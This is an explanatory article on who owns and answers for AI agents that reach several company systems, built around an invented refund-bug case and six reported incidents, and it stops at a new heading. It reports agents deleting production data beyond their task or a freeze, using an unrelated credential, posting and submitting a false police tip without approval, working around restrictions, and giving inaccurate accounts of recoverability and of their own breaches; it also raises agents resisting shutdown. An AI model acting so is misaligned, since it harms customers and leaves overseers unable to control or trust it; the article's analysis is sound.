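# Who Owns an AI Agent That Works Across Company Systems, and Who Answers When It Causes Harm

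## What does it mean to own an AI agent?

An AI agent is software that is given a goal and uses an AI model to choose a series of actions, which it carries out with tools. The model is usually a large language model, the kind that powers chatbots. A chatbot returns text for a person to act on, while an agent can send the email, edit the file or run the command itself, then check the result and choose its next step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as a loop of gathering context, acting and observing the outcome. The program around the model that runs the loop and executes the actions is called the "harness".

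Several people decide how much an agent can do. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, traces an agent's autonomy (how far it works without further human direction) to how someone configured it. Its tools determine its action space, the set of things it can do in the world. How complicated a goal it can pursue depends mostly on the underlying model and its memory. In a company, often one team configures the agent, other teams grant it access to their systems, and an outside vendor supplies the model.

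*Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most agents are not fully autonomous. Autonomy also differs from competence. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) sent email, ran commands and managed files on their own, but could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when they should defer to their owner. Models have improved since that study appeared in February, but a company that relies on an agent to recognise when to stop is still taking a risk that someone should have decided to accept.

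Before agents, several people handled a repair that touched support, code and data. A support worker wrote the ticket, a developer changed the code, a colleague reviewed the change, and a database administrator ran whatever had to run against production, the live systems that customers depend on. This was slow, but at each handover another person saw the work and was named in the record. A cross-system agent, one whose permissions reach systems that different teams own, can do the whole job in a single run. The teams still exist, but the work no longer pauses between them unless someone has built in a stop.

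### The refund bug

In this invented example, an online retailer has bought an agent from a vendor and connected it to the company's ticketing system, code and production database. A support engineer picks up a ticket about refunds that never arrived and asks the agent to fix the bug. The agent reads the ticket and changes the refund code. It then runs a database migration, a script that alters the structure or contents of a database, so that existing records will fit the new code. The engineer had not mentioned the database, and no person approves the migration. It overwrites 40,000 customer records and causes a nine-hour outage, and the retailer loses $600,000.

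The question "Who owns this AI agent?" has at least five meanings, and the scholarly vocabulary does not help much. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of "accountability", so any set of definitions is partly a choice.

*Ownership* of an agent is the authority to set its purpose and limits and to stop it, together with the duty to explain what it did. The retailer's head of support operations owns the agent if she can narrow its permissions or switch it off and has to explain its conduct afterwards. This has little to do with property, since the retailer may only rent the software. *Data Ownership in Government*, a UK government model from 2023, similarly defines data ownership by formal roles rather than possession.

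*Task responsibility* is the duty to do a particular piece of work. The support engineer had it for the refund ticket. Many companies assign work with a RACI chart (responsible, accountable, consulted, informed), in which several people may share responsibility for an activity but only one is accountable. The accountable person has "yes or no authority", according to a definition quoted by Cranefield and Oren. That authority is close to ownership.

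*Accountability* is the duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The retailer's head of engineering is accountable when she must tell the executive committee why an agent could write to the production database, and the committee can cut her budget or remove her.

*Liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm or bear a penalty. If a court orders the retailer to compensate a customer, the retailer is liable, regardless of how its staff judge one another's conduct.

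*Blame* is the judgement that someone did wrong. Colleagues who say the support engineer should have known better are blaming the engineer. People can easily make that judgement just because the engineer's request set everything off, but a person can cause something without deserving blame for it. Cranefield and Oren borrow an example from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick in which two strangers meet on a bus because a third passenger left the seat between them empty, and later they marry. The third passenger helped to cause the marriage, but nobody demands an explanation from that passenger.

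So the support engineer had the task and may well be blamed, but had no power over the agent's permissions. If the retailer just recorded the engineer as the agent's "owner", it would create what *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) calls "nominal responsibility", where someone is responsible on paper but lacks the authority to intervene. The study draws on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, but only six of its coded passages concern this condition, so it doesn't show how common such owners are. Still, it gives a reason to include authority in the definition of ownership.

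### An actor and a forum

Recent writing on AI often uses a definition of accountability from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens wanted to establish when European Union institutions were really accountable and when people merely used the word as praise. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

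Giving an account usually involves three stages. At the retailer, the head of engineering would explain what happened, the executive committee would question her, for example about why a support tool held a credential that could change customer records, and the committee would decide whether her explanation was good enough. Consequences may follow, whether formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as public embarrassment. Scholars dispute whether sanctions belong in the definition of accountability. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information.

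This narrow definition excludes transparency and control, which companies tend to count as accountability. A complete log of what the agent did is useful to a forum, but it doesn't create accountability if nobody has to examine it. Bovens treats control as a wider category than accountability. Orders, budgets and access limits steer conduct in advance without anyone having to justify anything, so a company could keep an agent on very tight permissions and still have no one who must answer for it. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications of language models, adds the requirement that the forum have standards to judge by. If the retailer never made a rule about who may run a migration, its executive committee will struggle to say what anyone did wrong.

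*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies much the same tests with AI itself as the actor and concludes that too many systems fail, because people cannot question them, discuss their conduct with them, or sanction them. For agents, questioning and discussion now seem easier to achieve than sanctions. An agent can keep a record of its run and explain its actions when asked, although how far to trust that explanation is a separate question.

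An AI agent does not face consequences as a human operator does. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, points out that human operators know, before anything goes wrong, that a reckless shortcut may later harm them. Engineers can retrain an agent, restrict it or shut it down, but it has no career or professional standing to lose, and the people and institutions around it bear the consequences. Nguyen and colleagues add that nobody can sue, fine or imprison an AI system, and that it has no concept of punishment. One of their interviewees, a computer science professor, compared it to a dog that bites someone, in which case the victim sues the owner.

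The part of this argument about remorse would also rule out companies, which feel none, yet Bovens accepts organisations as actors. But a company has money and a legal existence, and a fine on it reaches managers who have something to lose. A penalty on an agent reaches no one inside it. The agent is disqualified because it has nothing at stake, whatever one thinks about machine minds.

Cranefield and Oren take a more hopeful view of software agents as participants in accountability. In their fictional example, robots deliver supplies after an earthquake, and one arrives hours late. A human operator questions it, learns that it followed a rule about when to request fresh maps, and changes the rule. Later, several drones fail because the same operator had postponed their maintenance, and this time the operator's supervisor asks the questions. The example is a good argument for agents that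 can explain their actions, but people still order the remedies in it, and a person answers for postponing the maintenance.

One might try to close the gap by building agents that care about their own survival or reputation. DeBardeleben thinks this is possible in principle but probably unwise, because such a system could learn to hide its defects or resist being shut down. For now, the actor has to be a person or an organisation.

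### The owners a company already has

Companies were naming owners for services, data and processes before AI. The UK government's *Service owner job description template* makes a service owner accountable for the quality of a whole service, across all its products and channels. At the retailer, this might be whoever runs payments. *Data Ownership in Government* defines a data owner as a senior person accountable for the meaning, quality and distribution of a set of data, and for limiting access to it. Data stewards do the daily work under that person, and custodians look after the technical systems. In large organisations, the same model also includes process owners, who manage the risks to any data their process handles. The owner of the retailer's refund process may well work in finance.

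On-call engineers have a more temporary kind of ownership. Google's *Being On-Call* describes them as the guardians of production systems, and Google's *On-Call* says they diagnose, mitigate, fix or escalate incidents during a shift. Whoever was on call at the retailer owned the nine-hour outage from the first alert, despite having had no part in causing it.

These titles can mean less than they suggest. The UK government had just over 340 service owners in 2025, according to *How we transformed the service owner role on the Capability Framework* (2025), yet the Department for Business and Trade's *How we built a service owner profession* (2024) says the role did not exist in many departments. Software catalogues have a related weakness. Backstage is a widely used catalogue of a company's software, and its *Descriptor Format of Catalog Entities* includes an example record with a single owner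 line, which names one team. *System Spec*, the guide to the catalogue at Diamond Light Source, a British research facility, says the owner "bears ultimate responsibility" and is the contact when something breaks. It also says that automated processes should not use the owner line to set permissions in running systems. That is sensible engineering, but it means that a team can be listed as the agent's owner while other teams decide what the agent may access.

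A cross-system agent falls under several of these roles at once and fits none of them neatly. *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives every system a "system owner" who is responsible for it from procurement to disposal. The retailer's agent is a procured system, so it can be seen as belonging to the team that bought it. But the guide also defines a "system user" as an individual or a process acting on an individual's behalf. The agent fits that definition when it logs in to the database for the support engineer, so it can also be seen as an extension of whoever typed the request.

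The framework also includes an authorising official, who alone can accept the risk of running a system and cannot delegate that decision. An agent seems to need such an official, but NIST cautions in a footnote that these officials may take a narrow view and miss risks to the organisation as a whole. If three officials each granted the agent one permission, to read tickets, edit code or write to the database, each decision might be reasonable. The danger at the retailer came from the combination of permissions, which none of the three would have had to consider.

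Consultants have noticed the overlap, and they tend to recommend more owners. In *The Enterprise AI Agent Operating Model*, Fitkin calls for at least five for every agent in production: an executive sponsor, a process owner, a technical owner, a "context owner" for the information the agent relies on, and an owner for its operation after launch. This plausibly describes the work, but it also lets each of the retailer's five owners say that the other four are responsible.

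So who could be said to own the outcome of the refund bug?

- The support engineer, who started the run and held the ticket.
- The engineer's manager, who let the support team use the agent for such work.
- The process owner for refunds, whose process the agent was repairing.
- The service owner for payments, whose code it changed.
- The data owner for customer records, and the administrator who issued a credential that could overwrite them.
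- The team that configured the agent and let it run migrations without approval.
- The executive who approved the purchase.
- The on-call engineer, for the length of the outage.
- The vendor of the agent, and the vendor of the model inside it if that is another company.
- The retailer itself.

Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and describes four ways for a forum to deal with it. It can hold the whole organisation to account, which may satisfy a customer but doesn't settle who is responsible inside the company. It can start with the most senior person and pass blame down the chain of command, although the chains for support, engineering and data may meet only at the chief executive. It can pick any member to answer for all, which Bovens finds hard to square with modern ideas of guilt except in small, collegial bodies. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution. He considers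 this the fairest, but it requires knowing what each person did, decided and could have prevented. On the facts so far, almost everyone on the list could name someone else with a stronger claim.

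## What has gone wrong, and who was blamed?

Real incidents have set off the same argument that the refund bug would. At least six from between July 2025 and July 2026 are public in enough detail to compare what an agent did with what people said about it afterwards. The organisations range from Amazon and Meta to a course platform that one engineer maintained on his own. Some of the people who explained these incidents had a product to defend, and others wanted a vendor to put things right.

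### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Replit sells a platform on which people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, posted about his experience as he tried it. The agent was working in the development environment, where programmers test changes, but it could also reach the production database. Fortune reported that the project was under a "code and action freeze" at the time, which should have ruled out any change to production.

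The agent deleted the live database anyway, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. That was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. If he had relied on that answer, he might have given up on recoverable records.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run unauthorised commands, panicked at empty query results and destroyed months of work. The agent had just given him false information about the database, which it could at least have checked, so there is no obvious reason to trust its explanation of why it acted.

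Lemkin blamed the product. He accepted that Replit was a flawed tool, but asked how anyone could use it in production if it ignored orders. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. Replit began to separate development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not touch live code. The separation is probably the most important change, because the freeze had evidently left the agent able to write to production and so worked only if the agent obeyed it.

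### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported on a disruption the previous December at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. According to GeekWire's summary, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to an AWS system. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention, and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

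Amazon published a correction the next day. It attributed the disruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. Amazon also said the disruption affected only one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that, according to Amazon, Kiro asks for authorisation by default but the employee had "broader permissions than expected", and it was a "coincidence" that AI tools were involved.

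The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. They disagree over whether to call Kiro's plan or the badly configured role the cause. Amazon doesn't deny in its correction that Kiro deleted the environment, and a badly configured role doesn't make the newspaper's account of Kiro's plan any less likely.

Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment, but an engineer might well have looked for a smaller repair before removing something customers were using. Still, a narrower role would presumably have stopped Kiro's plan, however bad it was.

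"User error" is also vague. One person may have run Kiro and another, perhaps on a different team, may have configured the role, and Amazon didn't say which of them made the error. Calling the refund bug "user error" would blame the support engineer, although somebody else issued the credential. Amazon's main remedy, mandatory peer review for production access, changed the organisation's controls rather than one user's conduct.

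Amazon also had reasons to protect Kiro's reputation. It sells the tool, and Engadget reported that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80 percent weekly use and was tracking adoption closely. An employee who gave work to the agent was doing what the company had encouraged.

The Financial Times also mentioned a second incident. Amazon called the claim that a second incident affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon. So the denial was accurate about AWS, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that no second incident had happened.

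### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. On the evening of 26 February, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move another of his websites onto the cloud infrastructure that already held the course platform. He writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that the agent had advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

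Grigorev managed this infrastructure with Terraform, a program that keeps a record of what it has built and can create or remove everything in that record. He had recently changed computers, and the record was still on the old one. Terraform therefore treated the existing infrastructure as missing, and the agent began to build a second copy. Grigorev noticed, stopped it, and told it to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he fetched the old record and pointed the agent to it.

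The agent replaced the new record with the old one, and Grigorev didn't notice. It then proposed removing the duplicates through Terraform, since Terraform had created them. This seemed logical to him, and he let the agent go ahead. But the record now described the live course platform, so the command removed the platform instead.

The platform went down, and 2.5 years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries disappeared along with the automatic backups. AWS found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. To get a faster response, he had moved to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill.

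Grigorev wrote, "This incident was my fault." He had relied too heavily on the agent, and on backups whose recovery he had never fully tested. Journalists gave narrower explanations. Fortune (2026) named a small setup mistake on a new laptop as the root cause, while Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* treated it as a case of improper supervision. The missing record explains the duplicates, but the deletion also depended on the agent swapping the records, Grigorev letting the command run, and the database being too easy to delete.

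Grigorev took away the agent's permission to run commands or write files in this work. He now reviews each plan and carries it out himself. He also added deletion protection, separate backups, and an automatic nightly test that a backup can be restored. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he again took responsibility and argued that limiting access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

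He owned and operated the agent and administered the systems it reached, so he had no colleague to blame. He didn't blame Anthropic for the agent or AWS for the backups being deleted with the database, and he thanked AWS for its help.

### Meta, March 2026

At Meta, more people were involved between the agent's action and the damage. An employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report.

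The advice was inaccurate. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471*, an employee followed it, and sensitive company and user data became accessible to staff who weren't authorised to see it. The exposure lasted nearly two hours, and Meta treated it as a "Sev 1", a grade for serious incidents.

The employee who asked the question had done nothing unusual. The engineer operated the agent and had some responsibility for supervising it, but had not agreed to publish the answer. The agent wrote and posted bad advice, and on this account it needed only access to the forum to do so. Whoever followed the advice had the permissions that made the exposure possible. At least one other person contributed by setting up the agent so that it could post without asking.

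The agent posted without approval, but somebody had given it the means to post. The Information's headline called it "rogue", which suggests that it had escaped some control. Meta's spokesperson confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled". That may be true, since people can have access to data without misusing it, but it doesn't explain why they had access. The spokesperson's comment didn't include a remedy either. Requiring approval before the agent posts would have helped, and so might a second check on changes to data access, whoever suggests them.

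Amazon described a similar chain of events in March, in its second public correction of the Financial Times. The newspaper had linked several outages on Amazon's shopping site to AI-written code. Amazon replied that none of them involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon also said that the newspaper had already corrected some of its first assertions.

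In the same statement, Amazon said that the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had allowed a user error to have a broader impact than it should have. This is hard to reconcile with the wiki story. If an engineer followed a tool's bad advice and an outage resulted, the advice was at least one of the causes, although better containment might have limited the damage. The wiki is the more useful detail because whoever should have kept that page up to date contributed to an outage without using the AI tool, and would probably not appear in any record of what the tool did. Amazon said that it had updated its internal guidance, but denied having introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools.

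### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car hire firms, use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April it was using a coding agent from Cursor in its staging environment, where it tests changes before they go live. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the cloud company Railway hosted PocketOS's systems.

The company's founder described the incident on social media the next day. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent ran into a problem with a credential during a routine task. It found a different credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete, in nine seconds, the storage volume that held the production database and its backups. PocketOS had created that credential to manage web domains, but it gave far broader access.

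The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping clients rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

On 27 April, Railway's chief executive told Crane that the company had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware described the restoration as apparently complete. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both sides had confirmed the recovery by 30 April. The lasting harm was the disruption and any loss of trust among PocketOS's customers.

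Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Cursor's advertised guardrails against destructive actions had not worked. Railway had carried out an irreversible deletion without asking for confirmation, and had kept the backups in the same place as the data. He left the model's own responsibility for a later article. He said PocketOS would never have stored the credential if it had known what the credential could do, which makes Railway largely responsible for that mistake too.

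Railway employees differed in how much fault they conceded. Sarah Bedell, who works in marketing there, told Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, that a "rogue customer AI" had received a credential with full permissions. Her description puts most of the blame on the agent and the customer rather than on Railway. Her colleague Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also said that the request was properly authenticated and that Railway's system had treated it like any other. But he admitted that the process for creating credentials didn't make the right choice obvious. He added that Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, while the older route that the agent used had deleted immediately.

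Crane wrote that every Railway credential was in effect all-powerful, but Abdelwahab listed narrower kinds, including one that covers a single project. Crane seems to have been wrong that no limits existed, although he may have been right that he couldn't easily get a credential limited to managing domains.

Cursor, which built the agent, and Anthropic, which trained the model, are mostly absent from the public argument. Chandler's report quotes neither company, so the public has accounts only from the customer and the host.

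Crane also published the agent's explanation of its actions, which he called "the agent on the record". The agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had violated every principle it was given. But the rule it quoted as proof covers destructive commands in git, a system for tracking versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not one of them. Although the deletion was clearly outside the task and a sensible person would have asked first, the agent confessed to a clearer breach than the quoted rule supports. A company that relied on that confession to assign fault could miss a gap in its own instructions.

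Railway now delays all such deletions, including those of backups, for 48 hours, and said it would review how customers choose a credential. In his first post, Crane had been "appalled" by Railway's response and had contacted lawyers. After the data was restored, he wrote that he had always loved Railway's service and wanted to work with the company to improve its tools.

### The false police tip, July 2026

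The agent in this case caused harm outside the company that ran it. On 18 July Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models it sells to businesses. The model had to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It worked on the live internet, so it could reach forms that real organisations read.

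One of the pages belonged to a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in and submitted the tip form, writing, "I may have information regarding this case," as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The title of Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) indicates that the model had an instruction that might have prevented this. But "destructive" is an odd word to apply to a web form, and an agent could easily fail to see that the instruction covered it.

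The tip was marked as spam and never reached an investigator. Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September, Novaknown reported. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), the company told the police on 7 October, which was 81 days after the submission. The damage was small, but not because of anything Anthropic had done. A more convincing tip might have reached a detective long before the company knew about it.

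The police held the industry responsible and said that technology companies must stop their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement. Police officials also met Anthropic's representatives, as Rosenberg reported in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026). On 9 October, Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers several kinds of behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the incidents it had reported earlier from its cybersecurity evaluations.

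Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour to what it calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. That may be right for most cases, but it explains the police tip poorly. The model's job in the test was to complete tasks on web pages, and the obvious task on a page with a tip form is to send a tip. Testing a model on random live pages was likely to lead to something like this eventually. Anthropic's remedies cover both explanations, since it is changing how it trains the model and has cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

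### Whether the blame follows the facts

| Incident | What the agent could reach | Damage, as later known | Who blamed what | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit and SaaStr | Production database, despite a freeze | Database deleted; Lemkin recovered the data | Lemkin and Masad: the product | Separate development and production databases |
| AWS Cost Explorer | A live AWS environment | 13-hour interruption in one region | Amazon: user error over access. Financial Times sources: an agent without human intervention | Peer review for production access |
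| DataTalks.Club | The course platform's whole infrastructure | About 24 hours offline; AWS restored the data | Grigorev: himself | He runs every command himself |
| Meta | An internal forum | Nearly two hours of data exposure | Headline: a rogue agent. Meta: no user data mishandled | None in the spokesperson's comment |
| PocketOS | Production storage, through a stray credential | Days of disruption; Railway recovered the data | Crane: Cursor and Railway. Railway: a "rogue customer AI", and partly its own design | 48 hours to undo a deletion |
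| Police tip | Public forms on the live web | One false tip, marked as spam | Police: technology companies. Anthropic: mostly the model's persistence | No live web access in internal evaluations |

Self-interest alone doesn't easily explain whom vendors and customers blamed. It would lead them to blame each other, as Crane did, and as Amazon did if its own engineer counts as the customer. But Masad and Grigorev admitted fault. Doing so may have served their interests too. Lemkin had already told the story in public, so Masad had little to gain by disputing it, and Grigorev teaches engineers, who may respect a teacher for being honest about a mistake. But if both denying and admitting fault count as self-interest, no statement could count against the theory.

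Amazon's claim that the role was too broad is plausible and consistent with its remedy. Its claim that the AI's involvement was a coincidence is much weaker, because it has not denied what the Financial Times reported about Kiro's plan. Crane was right that Railway deleted the data with no chance to undo it, which Railway confirmed, but was apparently wrong about the credentials. Railway was right that the request was authenticated, but the phrase "rogue customer AI" leaves out the design faults that Abdelwahab admitted.

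Most of what people said was true, or at least defensible, but their interests seem to have influenced which of several true causes they put first. Self-serving explanations of this kind are hard to catch because every sentence can be accurate while the overall picture is lopsided. Crane's change of tone also suggests that interests affected emphasis. The facts of the deletion were the same in both of his messages, but by the second he had his data back, and he needed Railway as a host.

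The remedies are better evidence of what went wrong than the statements, since a company has less reason to spend money fixing something it doesn't believe was a cause. In five of the six cases, people restricted what an agent could reach or do, added a check on access, or made its actions reversible. Only Anthropic also said that it would change the model's training. This suggests that excessive access was an important factor in most of these failures, even where the agent's judgement was also poor.

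This argument is limited because people fix what they can. Grigorev can't retrain Claude, but he can take away its permissions in a minute. This matters less for the question of ownership, because an owner needs the authority to set an agent's limits, and the remedies show who already had that authority. The vendor had much of it at Replit and Railway, and Grigorev had it at DataTalks.Club.

It is harder to see who was blamed inside the larger companies. Amazon's correction mentions a misconfigured role but not the team that configured it. The retailer in the refund bug could publish a similar statement, saying that a user had started a run with broader permissions than expected. That would be accurate, but the support engineer would take the blame for a credential that somebody else had approved.

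### What public incident databases can show

Six incidents that journalists found interesting can't show how often agents fail or how often people blame the wrong party. Public databases seem to offer a larger sample. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI, and its editors summarise each incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that classifies incidents with AI-generated text.

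The AI Incident Database's entry on Meta rests on a single article from The Verge, which relied on The Information. Its entry on PocketOS, listed under *Railway API*, rests on three press reports, but all three go back to Crane's post, so they are closer to one source than to three. The editors qualify their claims with "reportedly" and "allegedly".

The OECD's entries are less careful. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered the data. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists significant data loss and leaves out the recovery. *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* refers to an in-house tool as "Meta's OpenClaw", although The Information had compared the tool to OpenClaw, which is a different agent program. The OECD warns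 that this information does not represent its official views, but anyone who counted permanent losses from these entries would get the wrong total. The errors on Replit and PocketOS both make the damage look worse, as one would expect if the database recorded the first alarming reports and missed later news of recovery.

Press reports also contain mistakes. Chandler wrote that none of Grigorev's preventive measures involved changes to the agent, but Grigorev had said in his post that he had disabled all its permissions.

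How these six cases came to light is a bigger problem. Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane posted about their own incidents. Reporters learned of the Amazon and Meta cases from insiders or internal documents. Only Anthropic disclosed an incident on its own initiative, and it withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request. A founder can choose to post about a deleted database. An employee of a large company usually can't, and the company may have commercial or legal reasons to stay silent. If the retailer fixed its refund bug quietly and nobody leaked the story, no incident database would include it.

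The databases also don't record how many agent runs went well. Chandler cites 698 cases, counted by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, in which an AI system took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions between October 2025 and March 2026. Chandler presents this as evidence that scheming by AI is increasing, but the number of reports could rise even if the risk of any single run stayed the same or fell, because people were also using many more agents over that period and had become more alert to their failures. The category is also broad, since an unrequested action may be only a misunderstanding.

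The databases can show that a kind of failure has happened at least once outside a laboratory. That is enough for a company to ask whether its own agent could delete its backups along with its data. The entries also lead back to the original accounts. The databases are less useful for finding comparable cases. For the Meta incident, the AI Incident Database's automatic search for similar incidents returned two entries about Uber's self-driving cars and one about crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot.

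## Who should own an agent that spans several teams' systems?

Several people at the retailer could have stopped part of what the agent did to the refund records. The support engineer could end the run, the database administrator could withdraw a credential, and the executive who approved the purchase could cancel the contract. But no single person could do all three things an owner needs to do, which are to set the agent's purpose, narrow all its permissions and switch it off. Appointing an owner therefore means giving someone the authority they lack, and some candidates would need far more than others.

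Four questions help to compare candidates for owner. Can they stop the agent? Do they know enough about the work and the software to judge whether the agent's limits are sensible? Do they control the budget for safeguards, such as separate databases, tested backups and reviewers' time? Do they gain from the agent's work? Although an interest in the results can cloud someone's judgement, an owner should share in both the benefits and the risks. A person who bears only the risks will tend to refuse the agent access, and a person who gets only the benefits will tend to ask for too much.

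### Six candidates

The operator is easy to identify because they typed the request. Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), in *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, argue that the employee who uses an agent is becoming the person who directs and oversees it, and that people stay accountable whether they treat it as a tool, an intern or an expert. That works for someone who asks for a meeting summary and then reads it. But the support engineer could have interrupted the refund run only by watching closely enough to notice a migration that nobody had mentioned. The engineer also had no budget for safeguards and gained little beyond a closed ticket. An agent may also have hundreds of operators, each using it for a single run, which leaves nobody to decide what it may do in general.

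The team that built or configured the agent knows its tools and instructions and can usually switch it off, but may know very little about refunds. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how PwC Singapore divides responsibility for three agents that draft sections of internal reports. A team called the AI Factory designs, maintains and monitors the agents, while a separate "use case owner" answers for whether the firm uses them responsibly. The division makes sense because a team can follow a specification exactly even when the specification is a bad idea.

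Some builders are also non-technical employees. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten practitioners and experts at companies that were expanding their use of agents. The paper describes non-technical employees creating agents with low-code or no-code tools, and those agents usually run with their creator's access. These employees can delete their agents but may not know how much the agents can reach.

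A business process owner has the strongest claim to set the agent's purpose. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026) recommends that a company ask, before building anything, which business capability the agent serves, who owns that capability, and which actions must stay with people. Whoever can answer those questions usually has a budget and wants the work done well. But the owner of the refund process probably can't read a migration script and has no power to withdraw a database credential. It is also unclear which process the retailer's agent belongs to, because it changed refund code to resolve a support ticket and might work on a delivery complaint the next day. Its regular work is resolving tickets, so the head of support operations is a more natural owner than the head of refunds.

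A central AI or platform team can stop any agent if the company runs them all through one platform. It understands the software, often has money for shared safeguards, and can readily see all of an agent's permissions. But it lacks local knowledge and doesn't share in the benefits of the agent's work. A team that is blamed for every failure and gets no credit when refunds arrive on time has good reason to delay. In an IBM survey of senior executives, 75% said that governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions*. Some of those delays may have prevented accidents, so the figure doesn't prove that central control is too strict. Scale is a more serious problem because a team that owned several hundred agents wouldn't actually oversee most of them.

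The owner of each system the agent uses can cut off its access and knows what the system's data mean. The retailer's data owner for customer records would have seen at once why an unreviewed migration was dangerous. But that person can't see what the agent does in the ticketing system, and the agent brings them extra work and little benefit. This is a good reason to give system owners a veto over access, but a weak reason to make any of them the agent's owner.

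The vendor knows most about how its product works and can often restrict it for every customer at once, but it doesn't know the customer's business. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that passes information to an outside partner. The model's provider cannot reliably know which partners the company has approved, so the deployer has to own that approval. The deployer also lacks information. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, argues that the organisation that must explain an automated decision often doesn't have the evidence it needs. A vendor should answer for its product's defaults, as Replit and Railway in effect did when they changed theirs, but it can't sensibly set an agent's purpose inside another company.

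| Candidate | Can stop the agent? | Knows enough? | Controls the safeguard budget? | Gains from its work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | One run, if watching | The task, not the permissions | No | A little |
| Team that configured it | Usually | The software, not the business | Sometimes | Indirectly |
| Business process owner | Rarely, without help | The business, not the software | Usually | Yes |
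| Central AI or platform team | Yes, if agents share a platform | The software and the combined permissions | For shared safeguards | Very little |
| Owners of the systems it touches | Each in one system | Their own system | For their own system | Rarely |
| Vendor | Often, for its own product | The product, not the company | For the product only | Through fees |

At the retailer, the head of support operations is the best choice of owner because the company can give her the switch and technical adviser she lacks. Making the platform team care about refunds, or teaching the vendor which customer records matter, would be much harder. For a general assistant that every department uses, the platform team is a better choice, with each department answering for what it uses the assistant to do.

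### One owner or several

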